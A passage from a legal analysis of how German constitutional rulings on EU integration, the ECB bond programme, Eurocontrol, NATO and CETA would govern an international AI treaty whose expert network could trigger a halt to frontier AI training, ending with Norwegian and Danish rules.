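They also doubted that extra votes would give parliament more influence. In a parliamentary system the majority normally supports the government, so it will usually approve what ministers have negotiated. The Bundestag would then share the blame for decisions it had not shaped. A required vote can even backfire, as with the emergency brake, which a government uses to protect its own legal system from an EU proposal. The German minister may use it only on the Bundestag's instructions, so a deadlocked Bundestag would leave Germany unable to stop the proposal.

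Others complained about the effects on the EU. Niedobitek (2009) doubted that the court's requirements were compatible with the Lisbon Treaty, which already lets national parliaments object within six months. *Right problem, wrong solution*, from the European think tank ECFR, predicted that Germany would screen all European legislation in advance and slow down EU decision-making. That prediction went too far, because the judgment requires votes only on a short list of clauses that alter the treaty or extend its reach, while ordinary EU laws pass as before.

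The fear of inertia is more plausible for an AI treaty, because a halt may be worthless if a dangerous training run continues for months before it takes effect. An extra vote on the EU's voting rules can wait that long without much harm.

The judgment also had defenders. Schorkopf (2009) considered it more farsighted than the court's 1993 ruling on the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the EU, and stressed that its reasoning started from the individual. On this view, the court was protecting citizens more than the state. The judges wrote that people should not be subject to a political authority they can neither escape nor influence on equal terms. Grimm, in *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State*, saw the ruling as an attempt to stop the EU from gradually becoming a state without anyone deciding that it should.

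The strongest argument for the judges' approach is that bridging clauses could transfer a great deal of power through small steps that each attract little public attention. Ministers would agree each step at a summit, where they might trade a veto for some other advantage. Requiring a Bundestag vote makes every step visible and gives the opposition a chance to object.

The argument about small steps is stronger against a treaty body that can keep lowering the compute limit than against a training halt, which would be sudden and obvious to everyone. Lowering the limit from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 and then to 10^24 would bring in many more companies, and each reduction might look like a technical update.

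Critics who saw the court as hostile to European integration may have misjudged it. Even in 2009 the judges allowed Germany to ratify the treaty, and in 2012 Zwingmann's *The Continuing Myth of Euro-Scepticism* questioned the court's reputation in light of its later decisions. Halberstam and Möllers themselves conceded that the flexibility clause was a real problem because its scope was almost unlimited, although they thought requiring a statute for every use was excessive.

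### When is advance consent enough?

The Federal Constitutional Court wrote that advance consent to a treaty change has enough democratic legitimacy only if the legislature can foresee the effects when it ratifies. Taken together with the decisions on individual clauses, this means that advance consent is valid if it is specific enough and parliament keeps a say over what happens later. The less parliament could foresee, the more formal its later involvement must be. An open-ended power needs a new statute each time it is used, while a change that the treaty already defines needs only a vote. Parliament need not vote if an outside body merely exercises a power that parliament has clearly transferred.

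The judges also required that transfers of power be revocable in principle, and they gave weight to the Lisbon clause that lets any member state withdraw, with effect after two years if there is no agreement on the terms. In the American debate, McGinnis objects that withdrawal is too blunt to control individual decisions, and that objection applies here too. The German court required parliamentary votes as well as the right to withdraw.

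As Halberstam and Möllers complained, the rule does not make clear how specific a clause must be to count as "sufficiently" specific, so judges would have to decide case by case. A treaty that obliged Germany to take whatever measures an expert network considered necessary would clearly be a blanket authorisation. If the treaty instead obliged Germany to stop training above 10^26 FLOP once the network had found a defined danger, the Bundestag would know what it was agreeing to, but not when the obligation would take effect. The judgment's treatment of the bridging clauses suggests that a German court might still want the Bundestag to vote on the timing, unless the court regarded the finding as the use of a power already transferred rather than a change to the treaty.

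## When can the German court refuse to apply an outside body's decision?

A treaty can be valid in Germany while a particular decision under it has no legal force there. The approval act gives domestic effect only to the powers that parliament agreed to transfer. If an outside body goes beyond those powers, its decision has no democratic basis in Germany, and German authorities and courts must not apply it. The Federal Constitutional Court checks for this through ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review. In May 2020 it used this review to reject both a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice and a two-trillion-euro programme of the European Central Bank (ECB). The judges found that the ECB had not shown its reasoning, a mistake that a panel of AI experts could easily make too.

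### A deliberately high threshold

The court set the threshold for ultra vires review in its Honeywell order of 2010. A German car-parts supplier had hired previously unemployed people on fixed-term contracts, which German law allowed without a specific reason if the employee was at least 52. One employee sued and won in the Federal Labour Court, which relied on *Mangold* (2005). In that case, the EU court had held that the German rule broke a general principle against age discrimination. The company argued that the EU court had exceeded its powers in *Mangold*, so German judges should have ignored the ruling.

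The German court can refuse to apply an EU decision only if the decision manifestly exceeds the EU's powers and causes a structurally significant shift of powers away from the member states, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *The Mangold judgment of the European Court of Justice does not transgress* (2010). The EU court must first have had a chance to rule on the question. Even an interpretation that no accepted legal method could justify is not enough unless it gives the EU a new power in practice. *Mangold* did not, because an EU directive already banned age discrimination at work, and the company lost its case.

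Justice Landau dissented, arguing that any act outside the transferred powers lacks democratic legitimacy, however small the shift. Pechstein, in *Zur Honeywell-Entscheidung des BVerfG vom 6.7.2010*, reported a fear that the court had reduced its review to a rhetorical façade.

Ten years later the court explained both conditions more fully. A breach can be manifest even if some scholars defend the act or it takes careful legal analysis to show the breach. A shift is usually significant if the act would have required a treaty amendment, or the use of one of the treaty clauses for which Germany has demanded a new statute since the Lisbon judgment. The EU court also has a margin of error, and German judges must accept its reading of the treaties unless it is objectively arbitrary.

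### Two trillion euros of bonds

At the end of 2014, prices in the euro area were falling slightly, but the ECB wanted inflation just below 2%. In March 2015 it launched the Public Sector Purchase Programme, under which it and the national central banks bought mainly government bonds from investors. The purchases were supposed to lower interest rates, encourage borrowing and spending, and so push prices up. By November 2019 the purchases had reached €2.09 trillion. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, was responsible for about 26% of the national central banks' purchases.

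More than 1,700 people complained to the German court. The EU treaties give the ECB power over monetary policy but leave economic policy mostly to the member states. The complainants argued that purchases on this scale were economic policy, since they made it cheaper for governments to borrow. They also argued that the programme broke the treaty ban on central banks financing governments.

The German judges referred these questions to the EU court, which upheld the programme in *Weiss and Others* in December 2018. It classed the purchases as monetary policy because their aim was price stability and the treaties allow central banks to trade in bonds. It kept to this view even though the ECB could foresee large effects on banks and national budgets, since any monetary policy has such effects. The EU court then gave the ECB broad discretion over whether the programme was proportionate, because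 the bank has to make technical choices and complex forecasts. It asked only whether the bank had made a "manifest error of assessment", and held that disagreement with the bank's analysis did not prove one.

### Why the German judges rejected the programme

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), which seven of the eight judges supported, declared *Weiss* ultra vires to the extent that it found the programme proportionate. In German law, a measure is proportionate if it is suitable for its aim, no milder measure would work as well, and its benefits justify its harm. The German judges thought the EU court had almost skipped the last step, because it had considered possible losses on the bonds but ignored most other side effects. Cheap borrowing could tempt governments to put off reforms. Savers and private pension schemes earned less, house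 prices rose, and companies that would otherwise have failed stayed in business.

The judges treated a missing step in the proportionality test as a question of powers because the ECB's mandate is limited by its purpose. If the bank may state its own purpose, and the EU court checks only for manifest errors, the bank can gradually enlarge its powers by describing whatever it does as monetary policy. Weighing the economic effects was supposed to prevent that. The judges added that the EU court looks at actual effects in nearly every other field, including discrimination and trade in goods. They called the EU court's reasoning "simply not comprehensible" and held that this part of its ruling did not bind Germany.

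The judges then reviewed the ECB's decisions themselves. They accepted its inflation target and, despite some doubts, agreed that buying bonds could help to reach it. But they found no sign in its decisions, press releases or officials' public statements that it had weighed the economic effects against that target. The EU court, however, had thought the published accounts of the ECB's meetings showed that the bank had considered side effects, including those on national budgets.

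The German judges held that the ECB had exceeded its mandate because, without an explanation from the bank, nobody could tell whether the programme was proportionate. They did not hold that it was disproportionate. Höpner (2020) likewise describes the bank's fault as a failure to document proportionality in its formal decisions.

The Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the ECB's powers more strictly because the bank is independent. Elected politicians cannot instruct central bankers, so central bankers' decisions have less democratic legitimacy, and the court concluded that judges must fully review the limits of their mandate. Independence protects how a body uses its powers but does not let it decide how far those powers extend.

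The complainants lost their other main argument, that the bond purchases violated the ban on financing governments. The judges had serious concerns but found no manifest breach. The central banks could buy no more than 33% of a government's bonds and had to divide their purchases among countries by a fixed formula.

Complainants cannot challenge an EU act directly in the German court, so the judges addressed German institutions. They told the government and the Bundestag to take steps to ensure that the ECB assessed proportionality. The Bundesbank had to stop buying bonds after three months unless the ECB adopted a new decision with a comprehensible explanation. Without such a decision, the Bundesbank would also have to sell the bonds it already held, though possibly over a long period.

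### Eight documents and a vote

The EU court responded within three days by restating that only it could declare that an EU institution had broken EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. An open conflict seemed possible because the ECB could hardly accept instructions from one country's judges. The ECB had already chosen not to attend their 2019 hearing.

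The Bundesbank acted indirectly, by asking the ECB to share its reasoning. The ECB's Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of the purchases at its meeting on 3 and 4 June 2020, and published an account three weeks later. It also let the Bundesbank pass eight confidential documents to the German finance ministry, which sent them to the Bundestag. Members could read them in parliament's Secret Records Office, and several soon became public.

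On 2 July, eight weeks after the judgment, the Bundestag passed a resolution by a broad majority stating that the ECB had met the court's requirements. The AfD voted against the resolution and the Left Party abstained. Four members of other parties objected that the documents were in English, partly classified and insufficient. The finance ministry and the Bundesbank agreed with the majority, and the purchases continued.

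Some complainants asked the Federal Constitutional Court to enforce its judgment and give them access to the documents. Its *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) dismissed their applications because the court cannot use an enforcement order to assess steps taken after the original judgment. Anyone who thought those steps inadequate would have to bring a new case. The judges added that the applications would have failed anyway, because the government and the Bundestag have wide discretion over how to correct a breach and violate their duty only if they do nothing or take plainly inadequate steps.

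The Federal Constitutional Court did not decide whether the ECB's assessment was good enough in every respect, according to its press release *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021). Bündnis Bürgerwille, on the complainants' side, protested in *Alliance Citizens' Will regrets decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2021) that most of the documents were secret and that even the court had not seen them.

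The court was therefore much more lenient when it enforced the judgment. It had demanded comprehensible reasons from the ECB, but it largely left politicians to decide whether the ECB had given them. Once the Bundestag has material to examine, a majority that supports the outside body can probably keep the court from rejecting a badly explained decision.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, took longer to settle its own complaint. In June 2021 it opened an infringement procedure against Germany, which allows it to take a member state to the EU court. According to Brussels Report's *Primacy of EU law is being undermined* (2021), the Commission thought the judgment breached the primacy of EU law and set "a dangerous precedent" for other national courts. It closed the case that December. One reason, according to Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB 'quantitative easing'*,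 was that Germany had formally recognised the primacy and uniform application of EU law. The German government also promised to use all means at its disposal to avoid another ultra vires finding. Because the government cannot instruct the judges, it can keep that promise only by dealing with disputes before they reach the court.

### The recovery fund and later restraint

The Federal Constitutional Court's next major case concerned the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which let the EU borrow up to €750 billion at 2018 prices. The treaties do not expressly let the EU finance spending with debt on this scale. The court's *Unsuccessful application for preliminary injunction against promulgation of the domestic act* (2021) allowed Germany to ratify the scheme while complaints were pending.

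In December 2022 the court dismissed the complaints by six votes to one. The majority had doubts about the legal basis but saw no manifest breach, because the scheme limited the amount and duration of the borrowing and tied the money to recovery from the pandemic. They also found that the scheme left the Bundestag in control of the German budget. Justice Müller dissented, fearing that the court was retreating from effective ultra vires review.

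The Bundestag had voted on the recovery fund and knew the maximum sum, whereas the ECB had expanded and extended its purchases several times on its own authority. This difference is useful for treaty drafters, because a German court has much less reason to suspect that an outside body is enlarging its powers when that body acts within a fixed limit.

The German court showed similar restraint in its 2025 *Egenberger* ruling on church employment. A Protestant welfare organisation had rejected a job applicant who belonged to no church, and it argued that the EU court had exceeded its powers by restricting church membership requirements. The German court set aside the labour court's decision against the organisation because that decision gave too little weight to the churches' autonomy, but it did not refuse to apply the EU court's interpretation.

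### Was the 2020 judgment justified?

Most of the objections concern what would happen if other courts did the same. EU law would mean different things in different countries if each national court could reject EU rulings it found unconvincing. *The PSPP Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2021) reports that the Commission acted partly to stop such decisions from spreading, particularly to Hungary and Poland. Nguyen (2021), in *A matter of principle*, thinks the Commission was right to act, because it must not accept treaty breaches by any member state or its authorities. Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well*, objects that the German judges dismissed a ruling they had requested.

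Other critics objected to the judgment's politics. An essay on the website Just Money called the judgment "not only puzzling, but dangerous". It argued that ordering the German government to press the ECB about German savings accounts, at a time of severe inequality in Europe, was German dominance presented as democracy.

The Federal Constitutional Court had already accepted that the uniformity of EU law would suffer if any member state could readily use its own courts to reject EU acts. But if states gave up the review completely, EU institutions alone would decide what the treaties mean, even when their interpretation amounted to an amendment. In support of keeping the review, the judges quoted the EU court's own ruling at an earlier stage of *Egenberger*, which held that legal limits would lose their effect if the organisation they bind could settle doubts about its own compliance.

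The German court is more persuasive on the principle than on its application to the ECB. An independent body that defines its own aims needs someone to check its limits, and a court that looks only for manifest errors may miss a gradual expansion of that body's powers. But it is hard to see a structurally significant shift of power in a gap in the ECB's reasoning that eight documents and a published meeting account could fill within weeks. If the purchases were economic policy, better reasons would not have made them monetary policy. The judgment also fits awkwardly with Honeywell, in which even unjustifiable legal reasoning was not enough by itself for the court to refuse to apply a decision.

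### What an expert body would have to explain

The ECB had discretion over its forecasts and choices because of its expertise, but it still had to explain them. Suppose the network of AI safety institutes announced that risk had become unacceptable and published only the result of its vote. A German court could not tell whether the experts had applied the standard in the treaty or replaced it with their own. The court could refuse to apply the finding even though the treaty and the approval act were valid.

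A badly argued finding would not always meet the threshold. The ECB's failure to give reasons was damaging because proportionality helped to mark the boundary between its powers and those of the member states. If the network overestimated a danger named in the treaty, it would probably have made an error within its powers. But if it stretched "loss of control" to cover job losses, it would be claiming a power over economic policy that no parliament had given it.

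The experts might also have to consider more than safety. The ECB had no mandate for economic or social policy, but the judges still expected it to weigh the effects of its purchases on savers, tenants and companies. By the same reasoning, a network mandated only to assess danger might have to explain why the danger justified the harm a halt would cause, and why pausing a single model would not be enough. The treaty could reduce this burden if the parties weighed that harm themselves and asked the network only whether specific criteria had been met.

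Some of the evidence would be too dangerous to publish, such as a test showing how a model helps someone make a weapon. The procedure used in 2020 suggests a solution. Members of the Bundestag read the confidential documents in a secure room, and the court later accepted parliament's conclusion. But the judges did not decide whether the complainants had a right to see those documents, and a company facing a halt would have a stronger claim to see the evidence than a voter worried about bond purchases.

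## How would the German rules apply to an AI treaty?

Germany could probably approve a training halt in advance and let it begin without a second parliamentary vote, if the statute defined the danger, the forbidden training and the penalty. The same approval would probably not let the expert network lower the compute limit later or expand the list of dangers. Both conclusions are inferences, because the Lisbon and bond-purchase rulings concerned the EU and no German court has ruled on a treaty that lets foreign experts stop an industry. The closest cases concern air traffic charges, nuclear missiles, NATO, a trade agreement and beef labelling.

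### Which article of the Basic Law applies?

Under Article 59(2), the ordinary rule for treaties, Parliament must consent by statute if a treaty regulates Germany's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation, and an AI treaty would do both. Germany is then obliged to the other parties to achieve the result the treaty requires, and German authorities do this under German law.

Under Article 24(1), the Federation "may by a law transfer sovereign powers to international organizations" (quoted in *German Constitutional Foundations of, and Limitations to, EU Integration*, 2013). The article applies when a treaty gives an international body power of its own inside Germany. The network would very probably have such a power under a direct trigger, because its finding would make a training run illegal without any further German decision. Under a confirmed trigger, the company would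 be obeying a German minister, so Article 59(2) would normally be enough.

The government might argue that Article 59(2) is also enough for a direct trigger, since the German halt law contains the prohibition and the finding is only the condition for applying it. The choice of article makes little difference when the treaty is approved, because both articles require a statute and one approval act can satisfy both. It matters more afterwards, because the Federal Constitutional Court has read Article 24(1) strictly but has given the government much more room to develop a treaty that parliament approved under Article 59(2).

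Article 23 replaces Article 24(1) in EU matters. It would apply if the EU joined the AI treaty, and it can also cover a separate treaty closely tied to the EU, as the court held in the case of the Unified Patent Court. If the EU joined alone, using powers it already has, the German parliament might never vote on a statute approving the treaty, and Germany would act mainly through its minister's vote in the Council. If the EU and its member states joined together, parliament would also have to pass such a statute. If the treaty required Germany to transfer new powers, Article 23's stricter voting rules would apply.

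### Air traffic charges and a later start date

The best German precedent for approving a power now and starting it later concerns Eurocontrol, an air traffic organisation that six European states founded in 1960. It managed flights above 7,500 metres and billed airlines for the service. In 1970 Germany agreed that Eurocontrol should also collect the charges for lower airspace, which Germany still managed itself. Parliament passed no separate statute approving that agreement, but it had amended the Air Traffic Act to allow the transport minister to let Eurocontrol collect the charges. The minister did so by an order in 1971.

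Air tourism companies objected to Eurocontrol's bills and to having to dispute them in Belgium. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed their complaints in *Eurocontrol I* (1981), but it began from the strict rule that only parliament can approve a transfer of sovereign powers, even a minor one. A minister's order is not enough, because the transfer changes the constitution's distribution of powers in substance. The outside body can then act directly on people in Germany, while the German legislature has no decisive influence over it.

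The court then relaxed the rule for later steps. Parliament need not pass a new statute for each step if the founding treaty, or the statute approving it, describes the later steps in definite enough terms. An essential change to the agreed programme needs a new statute, but a technical addition to powers the body already uses is less likely to need one. The judges thought collecting one more charge was such an addition. They also did not object to parliament leaving the start date to a ministerial order.

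So parliament can approve a power under Article 24(1) and let someone else choose when it begins. A company fighting a halt could still distinguish the case, because a German minister chose the date and the power was to collect a fee, a far less serious measure than stopping frontier training. The Federal Constitutional Court also warned that, for some institutions, the founding treaty itself may have to set the timing.

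The Lisbon judgment adds to the doubt, because it required a Bundestag vote even on changes whose content the treaty had fixed. But those changes would have removed Germany's veto over every later decision in a field, whereas a finding under the AI treaty would apply one known rule to one situation. On this reading, which no court has adopted, *Eurocontrol* is the better guide if the international body can trigger a single defined halt, and Lisbon is the better guide if it can keep lowering the limit.

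The companies in *Eurocontrol* also lost their argument about access to German courts. The constitutional guarantee of judicial protection covers only acts of German public authority, and Eurocontrol's bills were not such acts. The court accepted Belgian jurisdiction because judges in Brussels examined the disputes fully. But it added that a transfer of powers would exceed what Article 24(1) allows if it impaired the basic principle of effective legal protection.

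A direct trigger would therefore need a court or tribunal that could review the finding. If the treaty provided none and German courts could not review the finding either, the transfer would probably be unconstitutional, even if parliament had defined the danger precisely. A confirmed trigger avoids much of this difficulty because the minister's order is a German act, which the company can challenge in German courts.

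### An American decision on German soil

In 1983 the West German government agreed that the United States could station nuclear missiles in the country to counter Soviet ones. The Bundestag supported the decision by resolution, according to the legal study site Quimbee's *The Cruise Missile Case*, but a resolution is not a statute. The Green Party sued. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984), the party argued that sole American control over the weapons took away part of West Germany's sovereignty, and that stationing them required a special act of parliament. The court rejected both arguments in December 1984.

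The American president would have decided whether to fire the missiles, perhaps years later, and the result for Germany could have been far worse than a halt to AI training. Supporters of a trigger can argue that if the Basic Law allowed that, it should also allow a trigger based on a finding by a network that includes a German institute.

The missile ruling is good evidence that a foreign decision with grave consequences does not by itself violate the Basic Law, but it is weak evidence about a foreign decision that changes the law for private firms. Stationing missiles imposed no obligations on German companies, and it fell within foreign and defence policy, where the court gives the government wide discretion.

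### How far can a treaty develop without a new vote?

In April 1999 the leaders of NATO's member states adopted a new Strategic Concept. The alliance had existed to defend its members against attack, and the Concept added military operations in response to crises elsewhere. The German government agreed to the Concept without asking parliament for a new approval act. The PDS, a left-wing party in the Bundestag, argued that this amounted to changing the treaty without parliament's consent.

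The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the PDS in November 2001. It found that crisis operations were an important expansion that the treaty had not implied, but that NATO's 1999 Strategic Concept described them too generally to amount to an amendment. Without an amendment, Article 59(2) did not require parliamentary consent. The judges thought a wider duty to seek consent would create legal uncertainty and restrict the government's freedom to act in foreign policy.

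They admitted that a series of such steps could gradually change a treaty's content. But the Bundestag could question ministers, use its control of the budget, pass a resolution, and vote on new members and on every deployment of troops. The government would violate parliament's rights only if the alliance, as it developed, infringed the treaty's essential structural decisions or abandoned its purpose of keeping the peace. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar challenge over the mission in Afghanistan in 2007.

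*Quo Vadis Democratic Control*, an article criticizing the 2001 ruling, accepts that some loss of direct democratic control over foreign policy seems unavoidable. It warns that government bureaucracies will dominate international politics unless parliaments have other means of control.

The NATO ruling is the strongest support for a confirmed trigger. If the government may agree to a new class of military operations under an old approval act, it can surely carry out an obligation that parliament has already read and accepted. The argument is weaker for changes the network makes itself. The Concept did not oblige any member to join an operation, since governments would decide on each one by consensus. A finding under the AI treaty would create a duty at once, possibly even if Germany had voted against it.

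The judges also relied on Article 24(2), which lets Germany join systems of mutual collective security, and on the flexibility such systems need. Supporters could describe an AI treaty as such a system, because it is meant to protect its members from a common danger. A court would probably not agree, since the members would not promise to defend one another.

A company might prefer to rely on the rule, dating from a 1994 decision, that the Bundestag must approve each deployment of troops (German History in Documents and Images, *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr*, 1994). Parliament must vote on the deployment itself, even though it approved the alliance long before. The company could argue that a decision to shut down an industry should also require a vote at the time.

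An argument that the Bundestag must vote before a regulator stops a computation would probably fail. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court tied the requirement for parliamentary approval of military deployments to the Basic Law's provisions on defence, and to a concrete expectation that German soldiers would be drawn into armed conflict. The Basic Law has no comparable provisions for stopping a computation, so a court would have to create such a requirement.

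### A committee where Germany has no seat

CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, raised the problem of an outside body more directly. It set up a Joint Committee led by Canada's trade minister and the EU's trade commissioner. Both parties must agree to the committee's decisions, which then bind them, subject to any necessary internal procedures. The committee can issue binding interpretations of the agreement and amend many of its annexes and protocols, which make up most of the text.

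Around 193,000 people complained to the German court about CETA. They first asked it to stop Germany's minister from approving provisional application, under which parts of the agreement would operate before every member state had ratified it. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) refused in October. An injunction might have made the whole agreement fail and damaged Germany's reputation as a reliable partner, and the judges thought this harm worse than the risk of letting provisional application begin.

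The Federal Constitutional Court attached conditions, though. The government had to confine provisional application to matters clearly within the EU's powers, secure enough democratic legitimacy for the committee's decisions, and make sure that Germany could leave on its own. That December the court turned down further requests for an injunction.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) also rejected the main complaints, but it had concerns about the committee. Germany had no representative on it. Germany could influence the EU's position through the Council, but the Council normally decides by qualified majority, so the other governments could outvote it. German officials might then have no direct influence on a decision that bound their country, and German voters could hold nobody to account for it. The judges found it "doubtful" that such decisions would be democratic enough.

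The court left the doubt unresolved because the EU had dealt with it for the time being. The Council had recorded that positions in the committee would require common accord, which gave Germany a veto. The Commission had also promised not to propose amendments or binding interpretations before the court ruled. These safeguards covered provisional application, and the court did not decide whether the committee would be acceptable without them. A Bundestag committee held a hearing in October 2022 on the government's bill to approve the agreement as a whole. *Stellungnahme* (Mayer 2022) is an expert opinion for that hearing.

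CETA's committee raised constitutional doubts in Germany, and an expert network under an AI treaty would in some respects be harder to accept. The EU could block any of the committee's decisions, and CETA stated that nobody could invoke it directly in domestic courts. A network that decided by majority would give Germany no veto, and under a direct trigger its finding would bind companies immediately. The doubts would be greatest under the AI draft with a two-member American and Chinese council.

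The AI treaty would have an advantage over CETA if its network could only make findings, because the network would then activate a rule the Bundestag had already read, whereas the CETA committee could write new rules. A court might accept the network's power without a German veto although it doubted the committee's, but this is an inference, since the CETA rulings did not draw the distinction. A network that could also lower the compute limit would lose this advantage.

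If the EU held the seat, governments could copy the Council's promise of common accord. This would satisfy the German judges only if the EU's vote could stop a finding. The promise would also let any member state prevent the EU from agreeing to a halt, and other treaty partners might reasonably refuse that arrangement.

### What must the Bundestag decide itself?

Domestic law adds two limits, whichever article governs the treaty. Under the essential-matters rule, the legislature must take all the essential decisions itself where a law affects basic rights. Under Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, a person must normally be able to tell from a statute's wording whether an act is a crime.

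The Federal Constitutional Court's *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (2016), the beef-labelling order, shows how the second limit can invalidate a law that relies on outside rules. In March 2010, the owner of a Berlin kebab factory left 60 kg of fresh beef unlabelled and put incomplete labels on another 106 kg, and a local court fined him €25,000. Under the German statute, breaking directly applicable EU rules on beef labelling carried a penalty of up to a year in prison, but only if a ministerial regulation had named the particular breach as a crime.

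The Federal Constitutional Court declared the penalty clause void. Parliament had set the punishment and mentioned the general subject, but had left the ministry to choose which breaches were criminal. The court held that a ministry may fill in the details of an offence but may not decide what conduct to punish. The clause also broke Article 80(1), which requires a statute that authorises regulations to state their content, purpose and extent.

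References to outside rules are sometimes lawful. If parliament refers to a fixed version of the rules, it adopts a text it could read. If it refers to whatever version is current, which German lawyers call a dynamic reference, it may lose responsibility for its own law. The judges allow dynamic references within narrow limits, and basic rights can narrow those limits further.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld a similar clause in *Verfassungsmäßigkeit einer Strafnorm des Lebensmittel-, Bedarfsgegenstände- und Futtermittelgesetzbuchs* (2020). Prosecutors had accused a meat company's director of supplying pork that contained cartilage from the larynx and windpipe, which EU hygiene rules forbid. Here too, a ministry had to specify which breaches were crimes. But it could name only EU rules that matched rules it could have made itself under powers parliament had already defined, so it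 was left with technical details. The judges also expected people in the food industry to follow a complicated chain of references, and would presumably expect the same of an AI laboratory.

A training halt would restrict how companies use their computers and do business, so it would affect the right to property and the right to choose and practise an occupation. The Basic Law lets statutes limit both. It also protects research but has no clause allowing statutes to restrict it, so parliament would have to justify the halt by another constitutional interest, most obviously the right to life in Article 2.

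No court has said which decisions about an AI halt are essential. By analogy, parliament would have to choose the kind of training that stops, the compute limit, the danger that justifies stopping it, the maximum penalty and probably how the halt ends. A statute that merely punished anyone who "disregards a finding of the network" would resemble the beef law. It might be worse, because the network would choose the crimes, while in the beef case a German ministry did.

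The moment of activation is harder to classify. For a company, the date on which its work becomes illegal may be the most important part of the law. But the Federal Constitutional Court lets parliament take account of a need for quick rules, particularly when Germany is carrying out international requirements, and a halt could come too late if it required a full legislative process. Parliament can probably leave the date to others if it has defined the danger closely. If the date depended only on "unacceptable risk", they would be making a value judgement that looks essential.

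### Which design would need another vote?

The table applies the German cases to each design of the halt law. The entries on a new vote are all inferences from precedents that only resemble this situation.

| Design | Main article | New parliamentary vote at activation? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct trigger with a fixed limit and a defined danger | 24(1) | Probably not, though Lisbon leaves real doubt | *Eurocontrol* |
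| Direct trigger where the network may also lower the limit | 24(1) | Not for the first halt, but probably a statute for each significant reduction | Lisbon, beef labelling |
| Confirmed trigger | 59(2) | Very probably not | NATO strategy |
| Default ban | 59(2) | No, because the ban already applies | None |

Whether a direct trigger is constitutional depends on how precisely the statute describes the danger. Suppose the statute prohibited training above 10^26 FLOP if the international body published a finding that a model had escaped its developer's control in specified tests, for as long as that finding was in force. Companies could read in advance what might become illegal and why. They would also need to learn of the finding, so the law should require official publication in Germany. If the statute's only test were "unacceptable risk", a court would have good reason to require a Bundestag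 vote before the halt began, or to strike the law down.

If the network lowered the limit and breaching the new limit carried a criminal penalty, the beef-labelling order would be a serious obstacle even if Article 24(1) allowed the change. Parliament could reduce the problem by enacting a list of lower limits in advance, each with its own condition.

Under a confirmed trigger, the minister would issue a regulation under Article 80(1), and the Bundestag could question the minister about it the same week. This is the safest way to allow a halt to begin later without another vote. As in the American cases, a minister who must act on every finding adds less protection, because the judges in the CETA case looked at whether German representatives could actually influence a decision. If the minister had no choice, the court might apply the stricter standards of Article 24(1), which a precise statute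 could still meet.

If the treaty bans training by default, no international body has to activate the ban, so companies could not object that foreign experts had imposed it. They would argue instead that parliament was restricting their rights before anyone had shown that training was dangerous. When the network later found training safe enough to resume and lifted the ban, people who feared advanced AI might object. They could argue that the finding threatened their right to life, as the citizens who challenged the missiles argued about the stationing. They would want the Bundestag itself to decide whether training could resume, and no German case settles whether it must.

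## What do other constitutions require?

In Germany, the main uncertainty is whether parliament must vote a second time before a halt begins. In Norway and Denmark, lawyers would argue about how large a majority the treaty needs at the outset. An Irish government might have to hold a referendum. The British Parliament could enact a direct trigger by ordinary statute, and in China no court could strike down such a trigger.

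### Norway and Denmark: a larger majority at the outset

Article 115 of the Norwegian constitution lets the Storting, the national parliament, transfer state powers to an international organisation that Norway belongs to. At least two-thirds of the members must be present, and three-quarters of the votes must be in favour. But a simple majority is enough under Article 26 if the transfer is "of limited significance", and this exception has become the normal route. The Storting has used it 22 times for rules of the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to Norway.

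The Supreme Court of Norway considered the exception in *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023), a case about ACER, the EU energy agency that settles disagreements between national regulators about cross-border electricity cables. Norway is outside the EU, so a separate European authority adopts the decisions that concern it, closely following ACER's drafts. The decisions go to Norway's energy regulator, which must carry them out, and the government may not instruct the regulator. The Storting approved this arrangement in 2018, after voting 72 to 24 against using the three-quarters procedure. The campaign group No to the EU sued and lost in the Supreme Court, where all 17 justices heard the case.

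Norway normally counts as transferring power only if an outside body's decisions bind people or companies there without a further Norwegian act. The justices still treated the power over the energy regulator as a transfer, though only just, because the regulator had to obey and ministers could not intervene. Where a Norwegian ministry remained free to decide, they saw only an obligation under international law. Parliament could therefore probably approve a halt mechanism by simple majority if a minister could refuse to issue the order. If an independent AI regulator had to turn every finding by the outside body into an order, parliament would be transferring power even though a Norwegian official signed the order.

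The transfer of powers over energy was minor because ACER dealt with technical questions about existing cables, and only when the regulators had failed to agree within six months or had jointly asked it to decide. It could not set electricity prices or order new cables. The justices also considered whether Norway took part on equal terms, whether its authorities could correct harmful results, and whether the outside body made professional judgements or broader ones about society.

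A direct trigger based on "unacceptable risk" would do badly on the last test, and a council of the United States and China would do badly on equal participation. The government could answer that few companies in Norway train models above 10^26 FLOP. Even so, seeking three-quarters of the votes would be safer.

The justices also held that the Storting need not add up earlier transfers in the same field when it judges whether a new one is minor. A series of small transfers could therefore pass by simple majorities. This danger worried the German judges in the Lisbon case, although the Storting would at least vote on each transfer.

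Denmark's requirement is stricter. Section 20 of its constitution, quoted in *From Maastricht to Edinburgh*, requires five-sixths of the members of parliament to approve a transfer of powers to an international authority. If the government has only an ordinary majority, it can put the bill to a referendum. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in such a referendum in June 1992 and accepted it a year later, after Denmark had obtained exemptions.

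Section 20 also allows parliament to delegate powers only "to a specified extent", in a close translation of the Danish. The Danish Supreme Court (1998) unanimously found that Denmark's accession to the Maastricht Treaty met this condition. The judges accepted a description of the EU's powers in broad categories, but held that an international body may not decide the extent of its own powers. Danish courts can refuse to apply a decision that exceeds the delegated powers. They did so in the 2016 *Ajos* case, when they declined to apply to a private employer the unwritten EU principle against age discrimination that the EU court had used in *Mangold*.

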